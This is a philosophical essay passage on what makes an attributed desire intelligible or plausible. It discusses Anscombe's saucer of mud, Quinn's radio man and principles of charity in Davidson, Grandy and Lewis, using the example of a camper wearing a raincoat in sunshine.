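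Anscombe allows that people can want things for the sake of different goods. A thing can be pleasant, healthy, or fitting for someone in a certain position. The person may also be mistaken about it, as when a man drinks a useless tonic for his health. But as she writes in a passage quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009), the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", which include health but not being in a saucer.

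The good does not have to be moral, either. In one of her examples, a Nazi spends his last hour killing Jews because he thinks this befits a Nazi. We can condemn him and attack his reasoning, but it would be pointless to ask what further purpose he has in doing what he thinks is fitting.

Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. If someone acts on a want for a reason, we can ask what she wants the thing for.
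2. We can keep asking until she describes it as good in some respect.
3. Only some descriptions do this, because the respect she mentions has to be a real form of good.
4. The man who wants mud refuses to give any such description.
5. So we can't understand him as wanting the mud.

The last step may seem too quick, since he does keep asking for it. Anscombe replies with the example of a man who says that he wants a pin, but not for anything. We give him one, and he thanks us, puts it down and forgets about it. Why should we say that he wanted a pin, and not that he wanted to see if we would fetch him one? If he had carried it around all day, we would have some reason to think he really wanted it, and he could probably tell us that he felt more comfortable with it in his hand. She would also accept that a man who fetched his own mud and guarded it wanted to own something, though he might be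 an idiot.

Gosling thinks we may stop asking why too soon. A man who loves lobster becomes convinced that only healthy food is enjoyable, and buys a nut cutlet instead. When we ask why, he says that it's healthy. If we stop there, we will take him for a hypochondriac, when all he cares about is pleasure. So an interpreter can find a desirability characterisation that makes sense of the choice but isn't the person's own.

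Gosling gives a harder case, in which a man on holiday searches a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask what he wants breakfast for, he may be able to say that it's enjoyable or keeps him going until lunch, but he has never thought about this before. He always has breakfast, and it didn't occur to him not to. Yet he was clearly acting for a reason when he looked for the restaurant. We could say that "it's breakfast" is a desirability characterisation, but then we would have to count "it's lunch" and "it's tea" as well. Gosling raises the possibility that health and pleasure are like breakfast, and that we stop asking what people want them for only because we are so used to people wanting them.

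### The man who turns on radios

The philosopher Warren Quinn gives an equally odd example in his 1993 essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*. He imagines being disposed to turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want music or news, doesn't care whether the radio is tuned to a station, and isn't trying to achieve anything by turning it on.

While the mud raises a doubt about what we can understand, the radios raise one about what gives people reasons. Quinn's target is the view that desires are states that push people towards certain actions, and that such states are the ultimate source of our reasons. We can set out his argument like this:

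1. Suppose that a basic desire is just a disposition to act in a certain way, and that basic desires give people reasons to act on them.
2. The radio man is disposed to turn on radios, and not as a means to anything else.
3. He would therefore have a reason to turn them on, and it would be reasonable, at least to that extent, for him to do so.
4. But he has no such reason.
5. So step 1 is false.

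We could use the disposition to predict what he will do, and in a sense it explains why the radio is on, but only in the way a tap on the knee explains a kick. It doesn't show us anything that made the action seem worth doing to him, and Quinn thinks his opponents leave out this evaluation.

Someone could deny step 4 by saying that the man has a reason, but one so weak that we overlook it. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, defends a different Humean claim in this way. A thirsty hiker in the desert wants a glass of ale, and the Devil offers him one in exchange for his child's soul. Hubin suggests that the hiker may have a reason to accept, but that his reasons to refuse are so much stronger that mentioning it would be misleading. This doesn't help much with the radio man, because his case doesn't depend on competing reasons. Even if the radio were within reach on a dull afternoon,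 there would still seem to be nothing in favour of turning it on.

A better reply is that wanting something involves more than being disposed to get it. People usually feel drawn to what they want, but the radio man may feel nothing. Shaw (2021), in *Do affective desires provide reasons for action?*, discusses proposals by Ruth Chang, Declan Smithies and Jeremy Weiss that feelings of attraction and aversion explain how some desires give us reasons. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, analyses wanting something as being disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it. On that theory, a man who took no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on wouldn't want to turn it on. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, also distinguishes desires that involve feeling from mere goals, and thinks many philosophers confuse the two.

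Shaw doubts that these experiences matter because of how they *feel*, and looks instead to their function. But all of these philosophers could agree that the radio man lacks something that people with ordinary desires have. If so, Quinn's example counts against the idea that desires are only dispositions to act, but not against the idea that desires give us reasons. An interpreter who finds a regular pattern in what someone does therefore hasn't necessarily identified a want.

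### In defence of brute desires

Hume argued that a passion, unlike a belief, doesn't represent the world and so can't be true or false. Because he thought only something true or false could conflict with reason, he found nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He allowed that we might call a passion unreasonable if it rested on a false belief, as a fear of ghosts does, but even then he thought the belief was unreasonable, not the passion.

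He also pointed out that explanations come to an end. A man exercises because he wants to be healthy, and wants to be healthy because it hurts to be ill. If we ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason. Doody says much the same about his liking for sweet things, which he doesn't want as a means to anything and can't really justify. If nobody can justify the wants at the end of the chain, it seems unfair to demand a justification from the man who wants mud.

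Anscombe agrees that the chain ends. She thinks it ends with something like pleasure, where it no longer makes sense to ask for a further reason, and she thinks mud isn't like that. Humeans therefore need to explain why pleasure seems a good place to stop when mud doesn't.

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, uses grammar to explain why some wants are hard to understand. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, but someone who says it on a riverbank, holding a rod, wants to catch one. We can fill in the missing verb because we know what people usually do with fish. We don't know what people do with saucers of mud, so we can't tell what a man who says he wants one is asking for. If he explains that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and that is why we think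 he is weird.

The pin is puzzling because, again, we can't tell what having it would amount to. But Lenman argues that failing to understand *what* someone wants is different from failing to understand *why*. If a passenger asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, we are baffled, but she isn't talking nonsense. He seems right, and if so, Anscombe's conclusion is too strong, because we can attribute a want to someone without seeing any point in it.

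Familiar wants can need spelling out too. In one of Hubin's examples, a man desperately wants his estranged brother's respect, and a surgeon offers to operate on the brother's brain to produce it. The man can refuse without being inconsistent, because he wanted respect he had earned, or something close to it.

Lenman suggests that we expect wants to have a point because people share many wants and have learned to describe things by the features they tend to want in them. So desirability characterisations are real, but they may be "the children rather than the parents" of our habits of wanting. On this view, a want is strange only because it is far from what people normally want, an explanation Anscombe had considered and rejected.

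His reply to Quinn is similar. We won't learn what reasons are by looking at a single desire, however odd or ordinary. A creature that wanted only to go on eating plankton would probably never form the concept of a reason. But suppose a man turns on the radio because he wants to hear music, which he expects to enjoy. He also knows that he might come to regret a life without pleasure, and that people don't much like joyless company. His action now makes sense, even though all of this rests on what he wants.

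We can test this by giving the radio man more wants. Suppose he is delighted when a neighbour's radio comes on, saves up for old sets and is sad when one breaks. He still hasn't said what is good about a radio being on, but he sounds less like a faulty machine and more like an enthusiast. This supports Lenman, but we may simply have begun to suspect that he enjoys it, and Anscombe would accept enjoyment as a form of good.

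Rarity can't fully explain why the man who wants mud seems strange, since recording bat calls is rare too. But plenty of people are curious about animals or like being outdoors after dark, so a Humean can say that the man is stranger because his want isn't connected to any others that we share. This gives the Humean a good account of what a desirability characterisation does, which is to show how a want is connected to others that we share.

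Interpreters of either school also have a practical reason to look for what a person likes about the thing she wants, because knowing this helps them predict her choices. If the camper tells us she loves the rustle of the sleeves, we can expect her to choose a coat that rustles over one that doesn't. If all we can say is that she wants to wear this coat in this sunshine, we have no idea what she will do next. Doody notices the same problem with very fine descriptions of outcomes, which may leave us with a person whose concerns we find hard to understand and whose behaviour we can't predict.

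### Does it help to know where a desire came from?

Doody thinks people honour sunk costs because of a basic desire to hide their losses, so he needs to show that this desire is reasonable. He admits that we could rationalise any behaviour, however bizarre, by inventing a desire for it. Someone who wants to poke himself in the eye has, in some sense, a reason to do it, but it's still a silly thing to want.

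The usefulness of hiding them would explain only the cases where hiding them is useful. Doody also considers the distinction between *object-given* and *state-given* reasons. An object-given reason for a desire is something about the object that makes it worth wanting, while a state-given reason is a benefit of having the desire. If a billionaire offered to pay you for wanting a saucer of mud, you would have an excellent state-given reason to want it, but the mud would be no better than before. Derek Parfit held that no number of state-given reasons could make an irrational desire rational.

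Doody offers a "teleological justification", which explains why social creatures would come to have the desire. People often do better in teams, and they want teammates who are predictable and usually succeed. If you keep changing your mind, others can't predict you. If you lose a bet, they may think you have poor judgement, because they rarely know enough about how you decided to tell whether you were just unlucky. So you have reason to hide your changes of mind and your losses. People who cared about hiding them only when someone was watching would sometimes be wrong about whether anyone was, and others couldn't rely on them as much. Doody suggests that this is why we have come to care about it for its own sake, even when we are alone.

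He compares this with our taste for sweet things. Sugar is a source of energy, and creatures that liked it did better than those that didn't. NutraSweet doesn't have this benefit, but it isn't unreasonable to want it.

The comparison doesn't quite work as a justification. People who like NutraSweet want it because it tastes nice. They would want it for the same reason if our taste for sweetness were an accident, so the history of the desire adds nothing to their reason. People who enjoyed humiliating their rivals probably once benefited from it too, but few of us would call that desire reasonable on those grounds.

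Suppose the radio man grew up in a dictatorship where the police punished any household whose radio was off during the leader's speeches. He learned to turn on radios without thinking, and in a free country forty years later he still does. We now know why he has the disposition and what it was for, but he has no more reason to turn on a radio than Quinn's original man has.

Doody can point out that hiding our losses is still useful, whereas turning on radios isn't. That difference is real, but it shows only that the desire is good to *have*, which is a state-given reason. He also concludes only that it isn't unreasonable to give some weight to something you want. A Humean would accept this without the evolutionary story, and the story wouldn't persuade Quinn.

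The story of how a desire arises is more useful to an interpreter. If creatures like us would tend to acquire a certain desire, we should expect to find it in the people we meet, and we need less evidence before attributing it to any one of them. In Oesterheld's terms, the explanation raises the prior for that desire. It can also do this for unreasonable desires, such as wanting the pleasure of humiliating a rival.

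### Whims, compulsions and collections

People do plenty of things for no particular reason. Someone might stand on tiptoe to see if he can touch a spot on the wall, or stick out his tongue at his hostess because it just occurred to him. *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* notes that some actions are plausibly intentional even though the person had no reason for them. Anscombe agrees, and asks for desirability characterisations only when someone acts for a reason.

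But she doesn't think that "for no particular reason" always makes sense as an answer. If a man found every green book in his house and laid them carefully on the roof, we wouldn't understand him if he said he just thought he would. Effort seems to be part of the difference, since reaching for a spot on the wall takes a second, while moving the books took a ladder and most of an afternoon.

If the camper put on the raincoat for a minute, "I just felt like it" would be a good enough explanation. But we couldn't conclude from it that wearing the coat was worth the whole rental fee, because people don't usually value a whim that highly.

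Compulsions come in at least two sorts. A woman who goes back six times to check that she has locked the door may think the last five checks are pointless, but each one brings her some relief, and we can easily understand why she would want that. If she felt no anxiety and no relief, and her hand simply went to the lock, she would be more like the radio man. She might well say that she didn't *want* to check the door but couldn't stop herself. Quinn's argument gives us reason to believe her, although an observer who recorded only her movements could say she had a strong preference for checking locks.

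Collectors are a harder case for Anscombe. She imagines one whose great object is a collection of bits of bone three inches long, and says we would need to hear him praise it before we could understand him. She adds that real collectors don't say people can want anything, unless they are tired of being questioned. This is true, and most will talk about their collections at length. But much of what they say would apply to anything one could collect. They enjoy the search, want to complete the set, and are proud of having something other collectors lack. A man could say all this about saucers of mud from different rivers. So it seems that a desire for any object could be intelligible, as long as the person can and will connect the object with something else.

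Anscombe allows that someone can intelligibly want a thing because it is bad, if he can say what is good about its being bad. Milton's Satan says "Evil, be thou my good". Asked what is good about its being evil, she suggests, he might answer that obedience is slavish and that he keeps his freedom by refusing to submit. His want is then intelligible, because freedom is a form of good. A teenager who smokes because her parents have forbidden it could give a similar answer.

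This could make the claim empty, because with enough ingenuity we could find some good for anyone to be pursuing, just as we could find a ranking to fit any choices. The claim avoids this by requiring that the good be the one the person actually has in mind, which we can check. If Satan cares about not submitting, he should also resent orders to do evil. If he is happy to obey them, we have misunderstood him. If he said that he wanted evil only because it was evil, and felt no defiance or excitement about it, Anscombe would have to say that we couldn't understand him, while Lenman could say that we knew what he wanted and had never met anyone like him.

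### Unusual, unintelligible, irrational or wrong?

When people call a want "crazy", they may mean that few people share it, that they can't see the point of it, that it conflicts with reason, or that it is immoral. It is possible to find a case for each of these verdicts that escapes the other three, though one of the cases is imaginary:

| Case | Unusual | Unintelligible | Irrational | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
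| A woman collects airline sick bags | Yes | No | No | No |
| Everyone wakes up with the radio man's disposition | No | Yes | No | No |
| A man with toothache keeps putting off the dentist | No | No | Yes | No |
| A man hides a fault in the car he is selling | No | No | No | Yes |

Few people want to collect airline sick bags, but the want is easy enough to understand because the collector can tell us about the designs and the airlines that no longer exist.

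The man with toothache isn't unusual, and anyone can understand being afraid of the dentist. He is irrational if he minds the toothache far more than the treatment, knows this and still doesn't call the dentist. The fault is in how he acts on his wants, not in any one of them. Many Humeans recognise only this sort of irrationality, although Broome argued that they have to recognise other sorts too. Hubin thinks this criticism has special force because we are judging the man by his own standards. He can't dismiss it by saying that he doesn't care about his teeth, since he does.

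The man selling the car wants money and has found an effective way to get it. Followers of Kant would dispute the "No" under "Irrational", because they think immoral actions also go against reason. Hubin suspects that philosophers who argue this way often want a stronger criticism of immoral people, having found that such people ignore being called immoral. But if being rational meant giving other people's interests the same weight as one's own, a man who didn't care about morality could say he didn't care about rationality either.

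The universal radio disposition is the most doubtful case. It breaks no formal constraint, and it does no harm if people leave the radio alone when they have something better to do. On Lenman's view, it presumably wouldn't stay unintelligible for long, because people would find it familiar and stop asking about it, as they have with breakfast. Anscombe could answer that even after they stopped asking, they still couldn't say what was good about having the radio on. Her position seems stronger, because we do sometimes notice that we can't see the point of something we have always done.

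In real life, though, it is hard to find a want that nearly everyone has but nobody can say anything in favor of. The wants that baffle us are almost always rare, so we can easily mistake their rarity for what makes them baffling. We can also easily disagree about how to judge a case. Parfit imagines a man who doesn't mind agony as long as it comes on a Tuesday. Hausman calls this man irrational. A strict Humean would say that he is baffling and very unusual, but that he has made no mistake if he really doesn't care and his other preferences fit with that indifference.

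The camper's supposed love of raincoats is unusual. It is consistent with her other preferences and harms nobody, so it is neither irrational nor wrong. Whether it is unintelligible depends on what she could tell us about it. If she said only "I just want to wear it", we would understand her no better than before. If she said that she felt snug with the hood up, we could understand her, and we could check her explanation by seeing whether she kept the hood up.

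## Whose outlook sets the standard of plausibility?

When the camper says she feels snug with her hood up, we can understand her because most of us like feeling snug. The raincoat enthusiasts would have understood her without any explanation. What an interpreter finds plausible depends partly on his own values, so two interpreters might judge the same woman differently. Several philosophers have argued that this is unavoidable, because nobody can interpret another person without starting from his own outlook.

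### The principle of charity

The idea began as a proposal about names. In 1959 the philosopher Neil Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five claims about someone he calls "Caesar". Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a certain Latin construction, and married Boadicea. Wilson suggested that Charles is talking about whichever person the most of these claims are true of. Four are true of Julius Caesar and only one is true of Boadicea's real husband, so Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and is wrong about the marriage. Wilson called this rule the *principle of charity*.

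A year later, W. V. O. Quine applied charity to whole languages. He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual speaker. If her translation implies that the speakers believe obvious contradictions, she should suspect the translation before the speakers. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* (Jackman, 2003) defends a version of Wilson's principle and warns that it differs significantly from the principles that Quine and later Donald Davidson made famous.

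In his essay collection *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) extends charity to everything a person believes, wants and means. Working all this out from scratch is called *radical interpretation*. It is difficult because what people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, so an interpreter who knows neither can't work out either. We had a similar difficulty with the price of a raincoat.

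Davidson's solution is to hold some things fixed. Suppose a stranger utters the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it starts to rain. If we assume that she can see the rain and is saying what she believes, the sentence probably means that it is raining. We can then use the sentence to discover beliefs that we couldn't have assumed. If she says it indoors with the curtains drawn, for example, she probably thinks it is raining outside.

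We can interpret choices in the same way. Suppose the camper would pay up to $30 for a raincoat, and a dollar is worth 1 to her in any weather. If we assume she believes the forecast, which puts the chance of rain at 0.3, staying dry must be worth 100 to her. If she would pay up to $60 for a coat on her next trip, and minds getting wet as much as before, she must think the chance of rain is now 0.6. So we can infer a desire by assuming one of her beliefs, and then use that desire to infer another belief.

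Davidson thinks these assumptions are more than convenient. If a woman believes that a certain disease has no cure, she must also have many true beliefs about what diseases are. Otherwise, we would have no reason to think her belief was about a disease. Similarly, a belief counts as the belief that there is a dog in front of her partly because dogs tend to cause it. So people can be wrong about dogs and diseases only if they are right about much else.

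McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects that this would prevent traditional doubts about the external world and other minds from arising, which he thinks is absurd. Davidson accepts the consequence because he thinks such general doubts make no sense. Interpreters don't have to settle this dispute. McGinn would rather start with what a person perceives, and we would presumably still conclude by his method that a camper looking up at a clear sky believes it is sunny.

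### Using one's own values

Davidson makes a similar argument about values in an essay first published in 1986 as "Judging Interpersonal Interests". He imagines a woman deciding which of two people to sell her house to. She might judge that one wants it more than the other does. People often make such judgements, but it is hard to say what makes them true. If we multiplied all of one buyer's utilities by ten, we would predict the same choices.

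The economist John Harsanyi thought that ordinary scientific method could settle whether one person feels more strongly than another. He argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, we have no grounds for supposing that one of them secretly feels more strongly. Davidson replies that we have no grounds for supposing that they feel equally strongly either, because neither assumption helps to explain what they do. Other writers say that when we compare people's desires, we are really deciding how to treat them fairly, but Davidson wants a basis for comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

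He finds it in how the seller learns what the buyers want. To attribute a desire to a buyer, she has to describe what the buyer wants in her own words, for example as having a garden. What those words mean to her depends partly on her own attitudes, including what she would count as a good reason for wanting a garden. If the buyer's desire played a completely different part in his thinking, she would be wrong to call it a desire for a garden. So she has already related his values to her own before she consciously compares them.

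According to Davidson, anyone interpreting another person's choices has to look for preferences that are consistent with each other and that agree with the interpreter's own. Davidson presumes that similar causes lead to similar evaluations in both people, although other evidence often overrides this presumption. He also thinks that disagreements about particular things are usually easier to understand than disagreements about general principles. For example, a seller can easily believe that a buyer hates her wallpaper, but she would find it much harder to believe that he saw nothing bad about being ill.

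Davidson thinks the seller couldn't interpret the buyers correctly in any other way, so he isn't just advising people to be generous or sympathetic. He also doesn't think this makes her interpretation subjective. She would be distorting the buyers' desires only if there were some other standard for what their desires are "really" like, and he thinks there isn't one.

Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, doubts that this gives us a way to compare how strongly different people want things. He takes an example from Richard Jeffrey, in which Adam wants clam chowder for lunch and his sister Eve wants tomato soup. To explain why Adam would choose the chowder, we have to suppose that he wants it more than the soup, but we needn't suppose anything about whether he wants it more than Eve wants her soup. If we give each child's favourite lunch a utility of 1 and their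 least favourite a utility of 0, cheese sandwiches might come out at 0.5 for both. Adam might still care ten times as much as Eve about every lunch, and we couldn't tell from their choices.

Rossi seems right about this, but his objection doesn't show that the seller could work out *what* a buyer wants without relying on her own values. Davidson's claim that she couldn't is the part of his argument that bears on the camper, because we are asking whether the camper loves wearing raincoats, not whether she loves it more than someone else would.

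### Reasonable mistakes

If charity just means making people's beliefs as true as possible, it goes wrong when someone has good evidence for something false. Suppose a newspaper prints the wrong forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.6. The camper has no other information, and would pay up to $30 for a coat. The onlooker knows that the chance of rain is really 0.05. If he gives her the true belief, he has to conclude that staying dry is worth:

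30 / 0.05 = 600

If he supposes that she believes the newspaper, it is worth:

30 / 0.6 = 50

By being charitable about what she believes, he would end up attributing a morbid horror of rain to her.

The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the *principle of humanity* in 1973 as an improvement on charity. Under this principle, interpreters should attribute to another person the attitudes they would have had in that person's circumstances. The onlooker would have believed the newspaper if it had been his only source, so he should conclude that the camper believes it.

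Charity can be less crude than this. Davidson says that the easiest errors to allow for in other people are those we might have made in their position, which in this case gives the same answer as the principle of humanity. Siantonas (2023) proposes instead that the best interpretation is the one that makes a person best disposed to *know* things. This could also allow for the camper's mistake, since reading the forecast is normally a good way to find out about the weather.

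Grandy's principle is harder to apply to desires. If I ask what I would want in the camper's circumstances, I have to decide whether her circumstances include her tastes. If they do, I would want whatever she wants, and I am no closer to knowing what that is. If they don't, I will attribute my own tastes to her. Davidson similarly thinks the question "what would I prefer if I were you?" is unintelligible, because I could answer with either my preferences or yours. To make the principle useful, we would have to count the camper's evidence and upbringing as part of her circumstances, but not the tastes we are trying to discover.

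### Lewis's constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, builds allowances of this kind into charity. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light reaches his eyes and what every particle in his body is doing. We know nothing yet about his mind. Lewis proposes six constraints for working out the rest:

| Constraint | What it requires |
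|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has led |
| Rationalisation | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He and the people he talks to try to speak truly in their language, and expect this of each other |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
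| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | He has the same beliefs and desires whether we describe them in his language or in ours |

Charity and rationalisation matter most for interpreting choices. Under Lewis's improved version of charity, Karl doesn't have to agree with us. It is enough if he learns from evidence in roughly the way we do and has roughly the same basic values:

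our evidence → our beliefs → our desires

Karl's evidence → Karl's beliefs → Karl's desires

On Lewis's account, Karl and his interpreter share a method of learning, which leads from evidence to beliefs, and basic values, which lead from beliefs to desires. Lewis adds that this is only approximately true, because upbringing can also affect basic values. For example, Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

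We can use these constraints to exclude explanations that fit everything a person does. The reversed explanation of the camper says that she wants to get soaked but always does the opposite of what she wants. Rationalisation excludes it, because wanting to get soaked is no reason to put on a raincoat. We could add that she thinks raincoats make people wet, which would give her a good reason to wear one. But charity excludes this version, because she has seen all her life that raincoats keep people dry, and nobody who learned from evidence in roughly our way would come to believe the opposite.

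*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* argues that, on one way of applying charity and rationalisation, anything Karl did would trivially confirm both. This is a fair criticism of rationalisation alone, since we can find some beliefs and desires to justify any behaviour. It is less convincing when charity limits which beliefs and desires we can attribute to him, as the rescued explanation shows.

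Lewis accepts that the answer may be indeterminate when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and he suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he believes that two very different interpretations couldn't both satisfy them perfectly. He calls this a credo and offers no proof. If someone proved him wrong, he would conclude that we hadn't found all the constraints yet.

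### Contents that are too strange

Lewis soon added to his constraints. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, which reconstructs Lewis's theory from his papers and letters, Lewis was dividing them into two groups by 1983. *Principles of fit* connect a person's attitudes with her evidence and behaviour. *Principles of humanity*, which cover more than Grandy's principle, make some beliefs and desires more eligible than others even if they fit equally well.

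An invented example shows why fit isn't enough. A woman is deciding whether to leave money to her grandchildren. She thinks that they have a 0.9 chance of being happy after her death if she leaves it to them, and a 0.4 chance if she doesn't. Their happiness is worth 100 to her, and their misery is worth 0. We can interpret her perversely by swapping happiness and misery in all her beliefs and desires about the time after her death:

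| | Ordinary interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants for them after her death | Happiness | Misery |
| Chance of this if she leaves the money | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of this if she doesn't | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected utility of leaving the money | 90 | 90 |
| Expected utility of not leaving it | 40 | 40 |

On the perverse interpretation, she thinks money makes people happy until she dies and miserable from then on. All the evidence she will get comes from before her death, when money has the same effect under both interpretations. So both predict the same choices, whatever she learns. She may tell us she wants her grandchildren to be happy, but a stubborn interpreter could reply that by "happy" she means happy before her death and miserable after it.

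This resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Until that date, every green emerald anyone examines is also grue, but nobody expects the rest to be blue. Lewis holds that we should presume people don't believe or want things in such twisted terms. In one of his examples, a man wants a long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks.

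Lewis thought that green is a more *natural* property than grue, because green things resemble each other more than grue things do. If he is right, we have a standard of plausibility that doesn't come from anyone's outlook. But it excludes only artificially twisted desires like these, not a desire to wear a raincoat in the sun or a desire for a saucer of mud. To exclude a basic craving for mud, Lewis relies on a separate presumption about what people can want for its own sake, which he takes from everyday psychology. Elliott thinks that commentators have paid too much attention to naturalness, since it was only one of several such presumptions, which served mainly to choose between interpretations that fit equally well.

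### Making people reasonable

The philosopher Robbie Williams has developed a related but more demanding theory. According to Pautz in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, its basic idea is that the correct beliefs and desires are those that best rationalise a person's dispositions to act, given her perceptual evidence. Williams holds that her attitudes should both fit together and be *substantively* reasonable, which means that she responds well to the reasons she has.

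Suppose the camper puts on her raincoat in bright sunshine. We could interpret her as wanting to stay dry and believing that it is raining. These attitudes fit together and would make it sensible to wear the coat, but she can see the sun, so it would be unreasonable of her to believe that it is raining. It would be more reasonable to want to try out a coat before buying it, so this is a better interpretation on Williams's theory.

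Such a theory could easily give people too much credit. The driver who shoots another driver in a rage would have a more respectable motive if he thought he was defending himself. Williams could answer that the driver had no evidence of danger, so this interpretation would improve his motive but make his belief less reasonable. The camper who keeps forgetting her coat is a harder case. We could make her seem more reasonable by supposing that each time she decides the coat isn't worth carrying. That decision wouldn't be unreasonable given what she can see from the car, but she may simply have forgotten the coat.

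Elliott argues against the view, held by many philosophers, that Lewis also wanted to interpret people as being as rational as possible. Lewis wrote that in everyday psychology we credit people with "a modicum of rationality", and he warned against treating them as ideally rational. On Elliott's reading, the best interpretation comes closest to what everyday psychology leads us to expect. Since everyone knows that people forget things, Lewis could accept that the camper forgot her coat.

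Elliott also objects that Williams settles what a person perceives and what her options are before working out what she believes and wants. The example of an "option-fatalist" shows why this order might matter. An option-fatalist is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is always what she then does. If we interpret someone this way, she takes her best option however she behaves, so rationalisation can't exclude the interpretation. Elliott would exclude it on the grounds that nobody with a normal life's evidence would reasonably believe that she only ever has one option. He doubts that Williams can say this, because Williams settles her options before considering her beliefs.

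Williams (2023), in *Affect, Desire and Interpretation*, changes his theory so that interpretations must also take account of how pleasant or unpleasant people's experiences are. He does this to explain how we can compare one person's desires with another's. The change may help with Rossi's objection, because if Adam cared ten times as much as Eve about lunch, this might affect how they felt even if it didn't affect what they chose.

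### Evidence, or part of what makes it true?

Someone who calls an attribution implausible might mean that it is probably false, because people rarely want that sort of thing. On this view, plausibility is *evidence* of what people want. Or they might mean that plausibility is *constitutive*, so that a desire's being plausible is part of what makes it true that someone has it.

In Oesterheld's calculation, plausibility served as evidence. We started by giving a love of raincoats a low probability, but enough observations could have made us almost certain of it. Lewis is making a constitutive claim, about how the physical facts about Karl *determine* what he wants, rather than how we could find out what he wants. If plausibility were only evidence of something in Karl's head, someone who could look inside his head would no longer need it. Lewis thinks that even someone who knew every physical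 fact about Karl would need charity to get from those facts to Karl's desires.

In *Rational Causes*, a thesis on the concept of preference, Grüne describes a case in which plausibility alone can't settle why someone acted. Hans loves his grandmother and also hopes to inherit her money. He has visited her for each of these reasons in the past, and either would make today's visit reasonable, but he may have come today for only one of them. Grüne concludes that to explain an action, a motive must cause it as well as make it reasonable. Lewis can agree, since he thinks that desires are inner states that cause behaviour. Charity helps to determine which state is a desire for money and which is a fondness for grandmothers, but it doesn't have to determine which of them caused today's visit.

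Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also allows for people whose desires don't show in the usual way. He compares them to a faulty pocket calculator. An internal state of a calculator counts as storing a particular number because of what that state normally does in calculators of the same model. If a fault in one calculator gives the state unusual effects, that calculator is still storing the same number. Similarly, Karl might want fame even though nobody could tell by studying only him, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in people generally.

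But Karl belongs to many broader and narrower kinds of people, so it may be unclear which people to compare him with. Lewis accepts that if the answer depends on which kind we choose, there may be no fact about which answer is right. This is hard to believe about the camper. Surely, whether she loves raincoats can't depend on whether we compare her with all human beings or only with other campers.

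The constitutive view is most convincing for very general claims about desire. The reversed explanation, on which the camper wants to get soaked, fits everything she would ever do as well as the ordinary one does. If plausibility were only evidence, we would need to have learned that few people are reversed, and we couldn't have learned that by watching them. It is simpler to say that a state can't be a desire to get soaked if it always leads her to avoid getting soaked.

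We don't need the constitutive view to deal with unusual tastes. Few people love wearing raincoats in the sun, so we should want good evidence that someone does, but that evidence is easy to describe. She might wear them every summer, look forward to it, and complain when someone makes her take one off. If she did all this, it would be perverse to insist that she couldn't love it because we found it implausible.

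### People around here

An interpreter who judges plausibility by the people around him may misread anyone unlike them. Psychologists have measured how far people go wrong by assuming that others share their own attitudes. How serious these mistakes are depends on whom the interpreter is trying to understand.

Foreigners are often the easiest people to interpret correctly in the end. Suppose a traveller offers soup to a guest from a country where polite people refuse food twice before accepting it. She refuses, and he wrongly concludes that she isn't hungry. But he cares about politeness too, so to understand her refusal he only has to learn what counts as polite in her country. Lewis's version of charity allows for this because it lets people share basic values but differ in what they have learned.

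Eccentrics may differ from the interpreter in their basic values. Lewis allows for this by requiring only approximate agreement, but he doesn't say how close it has to be. If Karl can acquire a taste for raw eel, it isn't clear why the camper couldn't acquire a taste for raincoats.

Creatures very unlike us are a harder problem. Imagine a Martian with no interest in comfort, company or anything else we value. Lewis would interpret it by comparing it with other Martians, but he would still use human ideas of what it is reasonable to want. If its behaviour never made sense to us, we could conclude either that it had no desires or that we couldn't discover them. Davidson's theory supports the first conclusion, since he thinks that anything with a mind must be largely rational by its interpreter's standards, but that conclusion would be hard to accept if the Martians had built cities.

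Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies only on our own opinion, and asks, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He is right that an interpreter can use only the opinions he has. But an interpreter's opinions about what is worth wanting are different from his opinions about what people want. A man who hates opera can know that many people love it, and he should use that knowledge when he interprets the woman sitting next to him at the opera.

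Davidson would reply that people can disagree only against a background of agreement. This may show that the camper and the onlooker must agree about a great deal, but Davidson admits that it doesn't identify any particular attitude they have to share. They could agree about food, friendship, pain and the weather, and still disagree about raincoats. So his argument gives the onlooker no reason to reject this one taste.

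Grüne is more cautious than either of them. He warns against following Lewis in basing a theory of the mind on the platitudes of everyday psychology, and would adopt any particular theory only as a conjecture. An interpreter could also treat his own sense of what is plausible as a conjecture. He needs it to begin interpreting, but he can revise it when his interpretations lead him to expect things that don't happen.

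A different kind of reply is that sharing an outlook with other people is part of being rational. In *Rationality as Conformity*, Hosni and Paris (2005) wondered why certain principles for assigning probabilities seemed like common sense to them and their colleagues, even though they couldn't derive those principles from anything more basic. They suggest that the principles seem sensible because people who follow them reach similar conclusions. They therefore identify one aspect of rationality with choosing what you would expect a like-minded person to choose.

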